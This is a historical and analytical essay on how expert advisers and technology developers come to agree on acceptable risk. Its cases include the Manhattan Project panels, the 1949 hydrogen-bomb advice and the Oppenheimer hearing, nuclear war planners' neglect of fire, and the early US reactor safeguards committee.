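# How government advisers and the leaders of risky technologies come to agree on acceptable risk

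## What has to be explained when advisers and developers agree

Governments rarely know enough to judge a dangerous technology unaided, so they have asked experts about reactors, gene-splicing, spacecraft, food additives and banks, and now ask them about artificial intelligence. An adviser is an expert who gives a judgement at a government body's request but does not make the decision. Developer leaders run the company, laboratory or government agency that builds or operates the technology. The two often agree that a risk is acceptable, meaning low enough for decision-makers to proceed. They may well agree because the technology is safe. But an outsider would see the same agreement if the adviser had merely adopted the developer's way of thinking about the risk, and then the public would have learned nothing from the adviser.

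In the 1970s a gas company wanted to build a terminal for liquefied natural gas at Oxnard, on the Californian coast. The staff of the Federal Power Commission, the federal regulator, assessed the danger to the surrounding area, and so did Science Applications, a consultancy hired by the company. Both teams estimated the probabilities of many possible accidents and used them to calculate summary measures, such as expected deaths and the yearly chance of death for each exposed person. Both found the risk extremely low. They had agreed only that the risk of this terminal, on this site, was low enough. A resident of Oxnard might also have asked whether California needed the terminal, whether it could be built on an emptier stretch of coast, or whether waiting a few years would do much harm. Expected deaths at the Oxnard terminal can't answer those questions, which require comparing it with other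 options.

Problem framing is the choice, made before anyone weighs evidence, of which harms, causes and options an assessment will consider. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) called problem definition the controlling factor in many decisions about risk. An adviser who agrees to answer "is this design safe enough?" has already set aside the question of whether anyone should build it here and now, along with many of the reasons for saying no.

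Framing also affects the numbers. Engineers often estimate risk with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes of failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested different ways of presenting the reasons a car might fail to start. People hardly noticed what a tree had left out, and they gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. A car is much simpler than a reactor, but leaving out a cause lowers the total risk estimate for either. Suppose an analyst lists five ways in which a plant could fail, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The total comes to about 5 in 10,000. If the diagram omits a sixth cause, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the true figure is about 15 in 10,000, and checking the five listed figures will not reveal the error.

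### Facts and values

How likely an accident is, and how many people it would hurt, are factual matters, even when nobody knows the answer well. How much danger is tolerable, and for whom, is a matter of values. Two advisers can accept the same estimate of one death a century and still disagree about whether to accept the risk, because one gives more weight to the electricity and the other to the village downwind. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore concluded in 1980 that no single number can express acceptable risk for a society, because the choice depends on the alternatives and on what people care about. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, added that anyone judging a risk should also consider the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may bear the risk.

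In practice, facts and values are hard to separate. A scientist studying whether a chemical causes tumours in rats, for example, has to choose how strong a result must be before it counts. A strict threshold misses more real dangers, while a loose one raises more false alarms, so this statistical choice is partly a judgement about which mistake is worse. The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who compared four American regulatory disputes in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), counted this willingness to tolerate one error or the other among the biases that experts bring to uncertain data. Fischhoff and colleagues had earlier thought that trying to separate facts from values greatly clarifies a debate, even though separating them completely is often impossible.

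When an adviser and a developer agree that something is "safe", they may agree on how likely it is to fail, on whether that risk is acceptable, or on both. An engineer's training is a good reason to trust her on failure rates, but a much weaker reason to let her decide what risks a village should accept.

### Three explanations of agreement

The most charitable explanation, and perhaps often the right one, is that adviser and developer saw the same tests and drew the conclusion any competent person would draw. If so, experts with no tie to the developer should reach the same conclusion from the same documents. The adviser should also revise the risk estimate up or down when new data warrant it.

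Agreement can also result from selection, when the government body picks advisers who already agree with the developers. This need not be deliberate. In a young field, many of the people who understand the technology will have trained with those who build it, and Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that training in any discipline narrows people's views somewhat. Jasanoff gives the example of molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists, who may honestly disagree about what makes an experiment adequately controlled. A panel drawn from only one of those disciplines would not have that disagreement. The agreement should predate the appointments if selection explains it. An observer could test for selection by comparing what the members had published beforehand with the views of qualified people who weren't invited, and by watching whether the advice changed when the membership did.

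The remaining possibility is that the advisers arrived with doubts and lost them by working alongside the developers. Jasanoff expects something like this from her reading of the social studies of science, since people who negotiate over competing claims should converge sooner than people who stay out of the negotiation. Detecting it requires dated statements from the same advisers, made early and late in a period when the evidence stayed roughly constant. Ideally there would also be a comparison group who read the papers but never attended the meetings. But advisers also get evidence by working with developers. An engineer who explains over lunch why a valve cannot stick gives the adviser information as well as goodwill, and she may be right to change her mind. Developers can also come round to the advisers' view.

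One of Jasanoff's cases illustrates all three explanations: selection, contact and evidence. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was reviewing the national air-quality standard for ozone, and its official advisory panel found fault with the data and arguments behind the proposal. The agency then sought advice from a separate, more sympathetic committee under Carl Shy, whom Jasanoff describes as a "pro-health" scientist, which is a clear example of selection. At a later review the EPA was more conciliatory. Its official committee dealt with the agency's staff at least twice, could discuss questions that the agency had earlier kept for itself, and ended by supporting the contested method of risk assessment. Transcripts suggest that discussion helped to overcome some members' scepticism, which supports the contact explanation. But the agency had also substantially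 refined its method in the meantime, so better evidence may have played a part. The EPA was a regulator, not a developer, but the same problem of separating the causes arises, and even with transcripts nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Capture and groupthink

Two well-known theories offer more specific accounts. The economist George Stigler set out one of them in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The state can hand out subsidies, keep new rivals out, hold back substitutes and fix prices, and in return the industry gives political parties votes and resources. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways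 ran long hauls and so were less threatened by road competition. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and thus competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", now the standard name for steering public decisions away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry.

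Later scholars still study the question Stigler raised, but they qualify his answer. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits him with opening regulation to political analysis, without treating his conclusion as final. Another assessment on ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in his work, the first being that his sentence about acquisition claims too much. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a much higher standard for diagnosing capture. Anyone who alleges it should define the public interest in falsifiable terms; show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry; and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They give an example of how easily people skip these steps. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railway president that the young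 Interstate Commerce Commission would grow more inclined with age to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted it.

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the other theory, also in 1971, and expanded it in a book the following year. Groupthink is a cohesive group's tendency to suppress doubt to keep agreement. In *Groupthink*, Janis drew the idea from American foreign-policy disasters, including the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, had set out strong objections in a memorandum, but at the White House meetings he raised only a few timid questions. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him that the president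 had made up his mind. Janis thought that such people keep quiet mostly because they absorb the group's norms and come to believe that what the leader or the majority proposes is sound, rather than out of fear. One result is that the group discusses only a few courses of action, often just two, without anyone having decided to narrow the framing.

Janis's theory of groupthink has fared badly as a general law. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in 2000. Two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Other work that Aldag cites found more dissent and less self-censorship in cohesive groups, contrary to what Janis would have predicted. Aldag also stresses that Janis had only close groups under extreme stress in mind, and wanted to see practically all of the symptoms before anyone used the word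 "groupthink."

Neither theory alone explains why an honest, unpaid expert comes to see a risk as the developer does. In Stigler's theory, industry gains influence through votes and money, and such an adviser takes neither. The theory could still apply earlier, if an industry's political allies choose the advisers, but then that choice would explain the agreement whether or not the advisers were honest. The later term "cultural capture" describes capture through shared identity, status and relationships instead of money or threats. Janis does explain sincere error, but only within a single close-knit group in a crisis. That description doesn't fit a committee of professors who meet every month or two to review long files well, and the developer's staff belong to a separate group. Neither Stigler's theory nor Janis's covers cases in which the developer was right.

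### Four conditions of independence

An independent assessment is a judgement of risk that could have gone against the developer, and that decision-makers would have heard if it had. An adviser's approval is weak evidence of safety if she would have approved most unsafe designs too. Suppose a design is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and an adviser approves 95 per cent of safe designs and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Her approval raises the chance that the design is safe from 50 to about 83 per cent. If she would instead approve 90 per cent of unsafe designs, her approval raises it only to about 51 per cent, even though she may be just as sincere.

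Nobody can observe what an adviser would have said about a worse design, but an outsider can often find out who set the question, who supplied the evidence, who could publish, and what happened to advisers whose answer was unwelcome. Jasanoff's four disputes provide an example of each.

The EPA's ozone reviews show how an agency can control the question its advisers answer. At first the EPA treated the meaning of "adverse health effect" as a policy matter it could settle without review by its scientific advisers. They could examine the data, but the agency claimed the right to decide which bodily changes counted as harm. At the later review, it let them discuss the definition too.

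The case of Alar, the trade name of a chemical that regulates plant growth, shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a developer for evidence. The EPA's pesticide office judged that Alar posed a significant risk of cancer and should come off the market promptly. The agency's scientific panel replied that all the animal studies behind this judgement were flawed and unfit for a numerical estimate of the risk. The EPA then felt that it could only ask Uniroyal, the manufacturer, to run more studies. Environmentalists already suspected that the panel was on the industry's side, and having the manufacturer test its own product was unlikely to reassure them. Yet Uniroyal's tests apparently confirmed the earlier findings of cancer, so relying on a developer's data, though a real weakness, does not guarantee a result in the developer's favour.

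Public review changed the advice that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received on sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. The FDA hired a federation of biological societies to review the risk, and the federation chose a panel almost all of whose members had advised the FDA on sulfites before. That choice could have favoured people who already shared the agency's views. The panel drafted a report that favoured warning labels, then held a public meeting at which consumer groups, the food industry and scientists gave evidence. After the meeting, the panel reversed itself. It advised that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere and that the FDA should ban sulfites in some foods, notably the fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA did so. A panel advising in private would not have faced the objections raised at the meeting.

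The FDA convened a board of three scientists to hear evidence on aspartame, and the board concluded that the question of brain tumours needed more testing. The agency approved the sweetener for certain tabletop uses without waiting for that testing. An agency is entitled to overrule its advisers, and in this case critics could still cite the board's conclusion. Advisers' independence suffers more when an agency seeks out others who are more likely to agree with it, as the EPA did over ozone, because the next panel can see how the agency treated the last one.

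### What outcomes can prove

Later events are a poor test of whether advice was sound or independent. Stigler wanted to deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this approach, partly because almost any regulation leaves somebody better off. Aldag similarly criticises people who label whatever came before a bad decision groupthink. People can make the same mistake when they judge advice by whether an accident followed. Suppose advisers correctly put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 per plant per year. If a hundred such plants run for ten years and accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, and an accident would not show that the advisers judged badly. Now suppose that other advisers accepted a developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 per year for a single plant whose true figure is 1 in 100. That plant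 has a 90 per cent chance of running for its first ten years without an accident, in which case the reputations of the people who approved it would survive.

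## 1945 to 1954: the atomic scientists as advisers

In the spring of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, was a few weeks from testing one. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed an Interim Committee of officials and science administrators to advise on the weapon and on atomic policy after the war. The committee had a Scientific Panel of four physicists, all of whom were helping to build the bomb. Arthur Compton directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, Ernest Lawrence directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, where his staff were designing the bomb. Enrico Fermi had led the team that built the first reactor.

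### What the panel had to answer

The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's formal task, which covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation but did not mention whether to use the bomb. Compton recalled that its use had seemed a foregone conclusion from the start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said that the committee existed more to show Americans and foreign leaders that civilians had shared in the decision than to give advice.

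At the meeting of 31 May, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration of the bomb might persuade the Japanese to surrender. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the objections: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might bring American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the first real attack would be less of a shock. By the end of the next day, the committee had agreed to recommend dropping the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

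Two weeks later, the panel replied in writing to a request for comment on the weapon's "initial use" in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and to invite suggestions for cooperation. It reported that fellow scientists disagreed about a demonstration. The panel itself could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It ended by saying that it had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

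That disclaimer weakens the answer, because whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender depended much more on politics in Tokyo than on physics. Oppenheimer told a hearing in 1954 that the panel had known almost nothing about Japan's military situation, and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. The government had therefore supplied both the question and the most important evidence.

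### The Franck Report

Compton briefed his Chicago staff on 2 June, and some of them decided to write their own opinion. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired a group of seven that included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most after the war, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. The country could not monopolize the world's uranium. A bigger stockpile wouldn't make it safe either, since a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was crowded into a few large cities. The remaining options were to disperse the cities or reach an international agreement, which would require trust that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy.

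They therefore proposed to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that the government had even more reason to wait if it thought an agreement unlikely, because revealing the bomb would start an arms race while the American lead was still small. They guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome that lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

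The panel and Franck's group framed the problem differently. Their training and employer can't explain the disagreement, since both groups helped to build the bomb and knew the physics. The panel judged a demonstration by whether it would end the war with Japan, while Franck's group asked the government to treat the bomb as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency". The panel had considered the longer view, at least briefly. It reported that some scientists expected military use to improve the prospects for peace, and it sided with them. Franck's group wrote little about how many people would die if the war continued.

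Compton had doubts about the Franck Report but passed it to Stimson and urged him to study it. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the documents, also records what happened to later objections. Ralph Bard, a committee member, dissented on 27 June and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan. In July Szilard gathered about 68 signatures on a petition to President Truman, who never saw it. A military censor inked out passages of the Franck Report, even in the original. The dissenters could write to the officials above them but had no way to reach anyone else.

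Lawrence's motives are harder to determine than those of the other three. On 31 May he proposed a demonstration, and sixteen days later he put his name to an opinion against one. In the meantime he had heard sensible practical objections from the secretary of war and his circle. The record doesn't show whether the objections themselves persuaded him or the standing of the people who made them did.

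In August, with Japan defeated, the committee asked the same four men about future work in the field. In *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) went well beyond a research programme and told Stimson that the nation's safety could not depend wholly or even mainly on scientific and technical skill, and that only making future wars impossible would secure it. Franck's group had made a similar argument in June.

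### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists had by then dealt with a much larger risk among themselves. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is the best-known account of the calculation.

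Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. This reaction can spread through the air only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, chiefly by radiation from its electrons. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the gains with the losses over a range of temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate well above what they thought likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. They judged a runaway reaction unlikely but recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

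In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million, and it was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would never have been born.

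The story may well be wrong. Buck published it seventeen years after the event, and Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), does not contain the three-in-a-million figure. Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed to go on only if they could firmly conclude that the bomb would not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe denied the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, insisting that ignition was impossible and that the question did not involve probabilities. The calculation also gives reason to doubt the story, because its result, 1.6, is a ratio of losses to gains and not a probability. To get three in a million, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and there is no good evidence that anyone did.

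The people building the bomb chose the limit on acceptable risk themselves, whatever it was. They pointed out the danger, did the calculations and decided on behalf of everyone alive how much remaining doubt was tolerable. They were right about the physics, and any competent outsider with the same papers would probably have agreed. But how much doubt to accept was a question of values, and secrecy kept people outside the project from having a say in it.

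### The question of October 1949

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the atomic programme, which made the commission both a government body and a developer. The same law gave it nine advisers on "scientific and technical matters", according to *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952). Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee. Fermi was a member, and so was James Conant, who had sat on the Interim Committee. A separate committee on reactor safety followed in 1947.

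After the Soviet test, Teller and others pressed for a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The commission chose to ask its advisers questions that went well beyond technical matters. It asked whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the Super, whether the country would ever use such a weapon, and what its military value would be compared with the bombs the country already had.

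Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe. They heard from the commissioners, the commission's intelligence staff, a senior State Department official and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so this time the scientists did not have to guess at the military and diplomatic position.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more nuclear weapons of kinds other than the Super. All eight members wanted studies of how to expand the production of fissionable material, more effort on atomic bombs for the battlefield, and a new project to produce neutrons for making nuclear materials. They also strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb that gets extra force from a little fusion fuel, if tests planned for 1951 went well. Their opposition to the Super therefore did not come from a general dislike of nuclear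 arms.

The advisers wrote that the bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, to help ignite the deuterium. Only a full test could settle whether a given design would work. Still, they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers solved the ignition problem, they could keep enlarging the explosion by adding cheap deuterium until the bomb became too heavy to deliver. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles. The advisers could not tell whether the Super would cost more or less than ordinary atomic bombs for each square mile damaged.

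The advisers told the president that the project had a better than even chance of success within five years. This is evidence against the suspicion that they were presenting a moral objection as a technical one, because advisers who wanted to stop the project by exaggerating its difficulties would probably have given lower odds.

All eight advisers hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon, and all thought it would be wrong to begin an all-out effort at that moment. They disagreed about whether the commitment not to develop it should be unconditional. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others thought it should be, and signed the majority annex. They wrote that the bomb could only be used to devastate a vast area and might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Russians built one and used it, the United States could make a comparable reply with its existing atomic bombs,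 and that by holding back it could set an example that might limit the totality of war.

Fermi and I. I. Rabi were harsher in the minority annex, where they called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they attached the condition that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect another country's test and could retaliate with the bombs it had.

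In 1945 Fermi, Oppenheimer and Conant had all supported dropping the atomic bomb on a Japanese city. In 1949 they were as close to the weapons laboratories as most advisers get to a developer, yet they opposed the laboratories' most ambitious project, the hydrogen bomb. The end of the war surely mattered a good deal. But the commission had also asked them a wider question than they were asked in 1945, had done so before the government decided, and had let them hear from people with knowledge the physicists lacked.

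### Truman's decision

The commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), set out both positions. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues recommended against building the weapon for the time being. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to go ahead with the Defense Department's agreement. The memorandum also included the advisers' votes and views.

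Truman referred the question of the hydrogen bomb to a special committee of the National Security Council, and on 31 January 1950 he decided to proceed. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes his complaint that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into it, but concludes that he never had much doubt. In his letter to Lilienthal (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), he directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible.

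This wording made the order sound like a preliminary inquiry. The officials whose recommendation led to *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy review that Truman ordered the same day, asked whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge more fundamental decisions, including what to do after a successful test. The General Advisory Committee had in effect answered them in October, when it said that nobody could explore the Super without developing it and setting one off, so an order to find out whether it would work was also an order to build one.

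The public was told even less about the choice. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) announced that the president had told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The advisers had asked the government to declassify enough information for a proper public statement of policy. But their report stayed secret until 1974, so nobody outside the government could weigh their argument against the president's.

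### The case that the advisers were wrong

Dean thought that renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, shake the confidence of Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He also objected to giving up a weapon before anyone had properly studied its value as a deterrent.

Strauss attacked the advisers' consistency in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He accepted that the Super was a weapon of mass destruction on an unprecedented scale, but pointed out that the atomic bomb had been one too. He also reminded Truman that on 16 June 1945, the day it gave its opinion on a demonstration, the Scientific Panel had called thermonuclear reactions among the most important subjects for study. Oppenheimer and Fermi had belonged to that panel. Strauss had a point, although someone can favour studying a reaction and still oppose a crash programme to build a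 bomb from it.

Later evidence supported the critics on one point. Soviet physicists had been working on thermonuclear weapons before Truman made his decision. In August 1953 they tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. If he was right, the majority's hope of leading by example was unrealistic. His account does less to weaken the majority's other claim, that a large stock of atomic bombs would deter a Soviet Super. The commission supported that claim in its own memorandum, where it estimated that the Super might not greatly increase the area American bombs could destroy by 1956.

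The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952, well within the five years the committee had forecast. The forecast deserves less credit than this suggests, because the device used a new design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out in 1951, after the approach the committee had considered ran into serious trouble.

Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb when he saw the new design. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes him as saying that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". An adviser ought to respond to new evidence, and the design provided plenty. But in 1949 he had signed an annex that objected to slaughtering civilians, and a design more likely to work made that objection more pressing. He may have come to think that the Russians would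 build the weapon whatever Americans did, or the elegance of the physics may have distracted him from his earlier objection, or both.

### What happened to the adviser

In December 1953 the AEC, now under Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. A former congressional aide had alleged that he was probably a Soviet agent. The commission's charges dealt mostly with his Communist associations before and during the war, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954.

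Much of the hearing examined Oppenheimer's advice. *The Oppenheimer Case*, an essay on the transcript, describes long days spent on his attitude to thermonuclear research, his influence on colleagues and the military policies he had favoured. A Time article, also titled *The Oppenheimer Case*, reports how Roger Robb, counsel for the board, questioned him about the 1949 meeting. Oppenheimer testified that he had not known the view of Seaborg, who was absent. Robb then produced a letter in which Seaborg had told Oppenheimer, before the meeting, that he reluctantly could not conclude that the country should hold back. The letter weakens the report's unanimity, because it shows that Seaborg, the ninth member and a signatory of the Franck Report, leaned the other way.

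The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result on 29 June by four votes to one, with Henry Smyth dissenting. Its majority said it relied on defects in his character and on his associations, and did not hold his opinion on the bomb against him. The criticism of his character had some basis, since he admitted having lied to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But Groves and others had known about that episode for years while the government went on using him. Rabi told the board that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and that the government could have stopped asking for his advice if it no longer wanted it. In 2022 the secretary of energy vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

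The committee's judgement in 1949 was fully independent. The committee was free to go against the developer and did, and its judgement reached the president. Truman was entitled to overrule it. The hearing was a different matter, because it allowed a man's past advice to count in deciding whether he could be trusted with secrets. Other advisers noticed, and Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) describes how scientific societies had to weigh their response to the commission. No one can say how many scientists softened their advice afterwards, because people who keep an objection to themselves seldom write it down.

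### Why the war planners left out fire

A problem framing that everyone inside an organisation shares leaves much less of a record than a dispute like the one over the hydrogen bomb, which produced memoranda, annexes and a transcript. The Stanford scholar Lynn Eden found such a framing in how American planners estimated what nuclear weapons would do to their targets. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), she asks why, for about half a century, the planners counted damage from blast and left out damage from fire, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima.

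Eden explains the omission by "organisational frames", the ways an organisation defines its problems, decides what would count as a solution and builds up knowledge to match. The Army Air Forces entered the Second World War committed to precision bombing, the destruction of chosen factories and installations with high explosive. The doctrine survived even though American crews went on to burn Japanese cities. After the war, Air Force analysts still thought about particular structures, and wanted to know how hard a bomb had to hit a building to wreck it.

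Answering that question required structural engineers, so the Air Force recruited and funded them. Fire-protection engineers had worked out during the war how fires from incendiary raids would spread, but they had little part in the new work. At the nuclear tests of the 1950s, engineers put up buildings and instruments to measure how structures behaved under blast. They turned the results into a system of vulnerability numbers, which officials printed in handbooks. A planner could look up a type of target, combine its number with the size of the bomb and the distance, and find the probability of severe damage. The handbooks had no comparable method for fire. By then planners could predict blast but not fire, and many concluded that fire was unpredictable by nature.

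Eden uses the example of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon to illustrate the fire damage this left out. She estimates that within tens of minutes a single mass fire would cover everything within 3.5 to 4.5 miles, or roughly 40 to 65 square miles. For weapons of this size, she expects fire to destroy a considerably larger area than blast. Planners who counted only blast would therefore have asked for more warheads, and more powerful ones, than their goals required.

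The planners had a serious reason for counting only blast damage. Fire depends on the weather, the season, the contents of buildings and the gaps between them, whereas a blast wave behaves much the same on any day. An officer ordered to be sure of destroying a target has good reason to count only the damage he can rely on. Eden answers by citing physicists such as Harold Brode and Theodore Postol, who argued that a large weapon starts so many fires at once that the rising hot air draws in hurricane-force winds, after which the local weather makes little difference. Their case rests on models and on a few wartime fires from much smaller attacks, so some doubt about the physics is reasonable. But doubt about fire can't by itself explain why the government spent so heavily to reduce its uncertainty about blast and, for so long, spent so little to do the same for fire.

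No contractor had to bribe or bully anyone to get this result. An outside expert who checked the blast tables would have found them very good, and would have had no reason to notice that they left out fire unless he had asked what else a nuclear weapon does to a city. Brode and his colleagues did ask, and with Defense Nuclear Agency funding they developed a way to predict fire and blast together. In the early 1990s the government came close to adopting it for war planning, then dropped the effort.

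## 1947 to 2026: the committee that reviews American reactors

In June 1947, the AEC appointed a standing group of outsiders, the Reactor Safeguards Committee, to advise it on the hazards of the reactors that it and its contractors wanted to build. The planners who counted only blast had no such group to ask what their tables left out. Edward Teller chaired the committee for six years. A second committee, on reactor sites, followed in 1950. In 1953, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS History*, the AEC merged the two to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

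The AEC promoted reactors as well as judging their safety, so Teller's committee was advising a developer about its own projects. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) quotes his later remark that the committee was "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". The AEC no longer exists, but the ACRS still reviews reactors. Over nearly eighty years, the questions it answers and the people who choose those questions have changed a great deal.

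### Distance as the main safeguard

In 1950 Teller's committee made its main safeguard a circle free of residents, which the operator was to keep around each reactor. The circle's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, and a power station turns about a third of it into electricity. A 10-kilowatt research reactor needed a radius of about 170 feet. A reactor of 1,000 megawatts, or a million kilowatts, needed 10 miles, and one of 3,000 megawatts, a common size by the 1970s, would have needed about 17 miles.

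The formula assumed a severe accident with little to hold back the radioactive material. A reactor's stock of that material grows roughly in proportion to its power. If the dose to someone downwind falls with the square of the distance, the distance at which it drops to a given limit grows with the square root of the power. Doubling the power therefore doubles the area of the circle. The formula gives about 200 acres per megawatt of heat, or 314 square miles for the 1,000-megawatt reactor.

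Anyone with a map and the reactor's power rating could check whether a site complied with the formula. The check didn't involve the developer's opinion of its own valves and pumps, so on this point the committee hardly depended on the developer for evidence. The formula was also crude, since it ignored the wind and how carefully the reactor was designed.

Remote sites worked for the government's own test reactors. The AEC chose a site in the Idaho desert for them in 1949, partly because the committee had objected to putting a powerful one near Chicago. But electricity companies had customers in cities, and keeping a ten-mile radius around a reactor empty would have required them to buy a great deal of land and build long transmission lines.

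The alternative came from a developer, General Electric, whose Knolls laboratory wanted to test a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, on a site too small for the formula. It offered to put the reactor inside a containment, a steel sphere 225 feet across and strong enough to hold what an accident released, and the committee accepted. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, about 25 miles from Pittsburgh. Its reactor produced roughly 230 megawatts of heat, for which the formula required a site with a radius of 4.8 miles, or about 72 square miles. The site covered only a few hundred acres, but the reactor had a containment.

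A good steel shell holds back radioactive gas, so an independent engineer might well have made the same exchange. But the committee now had to judge how much the shell would leak and what pressure it could withstand, and most of the evidence on both came from the people who wanted to build it.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, and would be cooled by liquid sodium. The company later named it after Enrico Fermi. Weeks before the application, a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test.

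The committee told the AEC in an internal report that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run on that site without danger to the public. It was unsure whether the company could settle the matter on its proposed schedule, and it recommended that the AEC expand its own breeder experiments to get the missing data.

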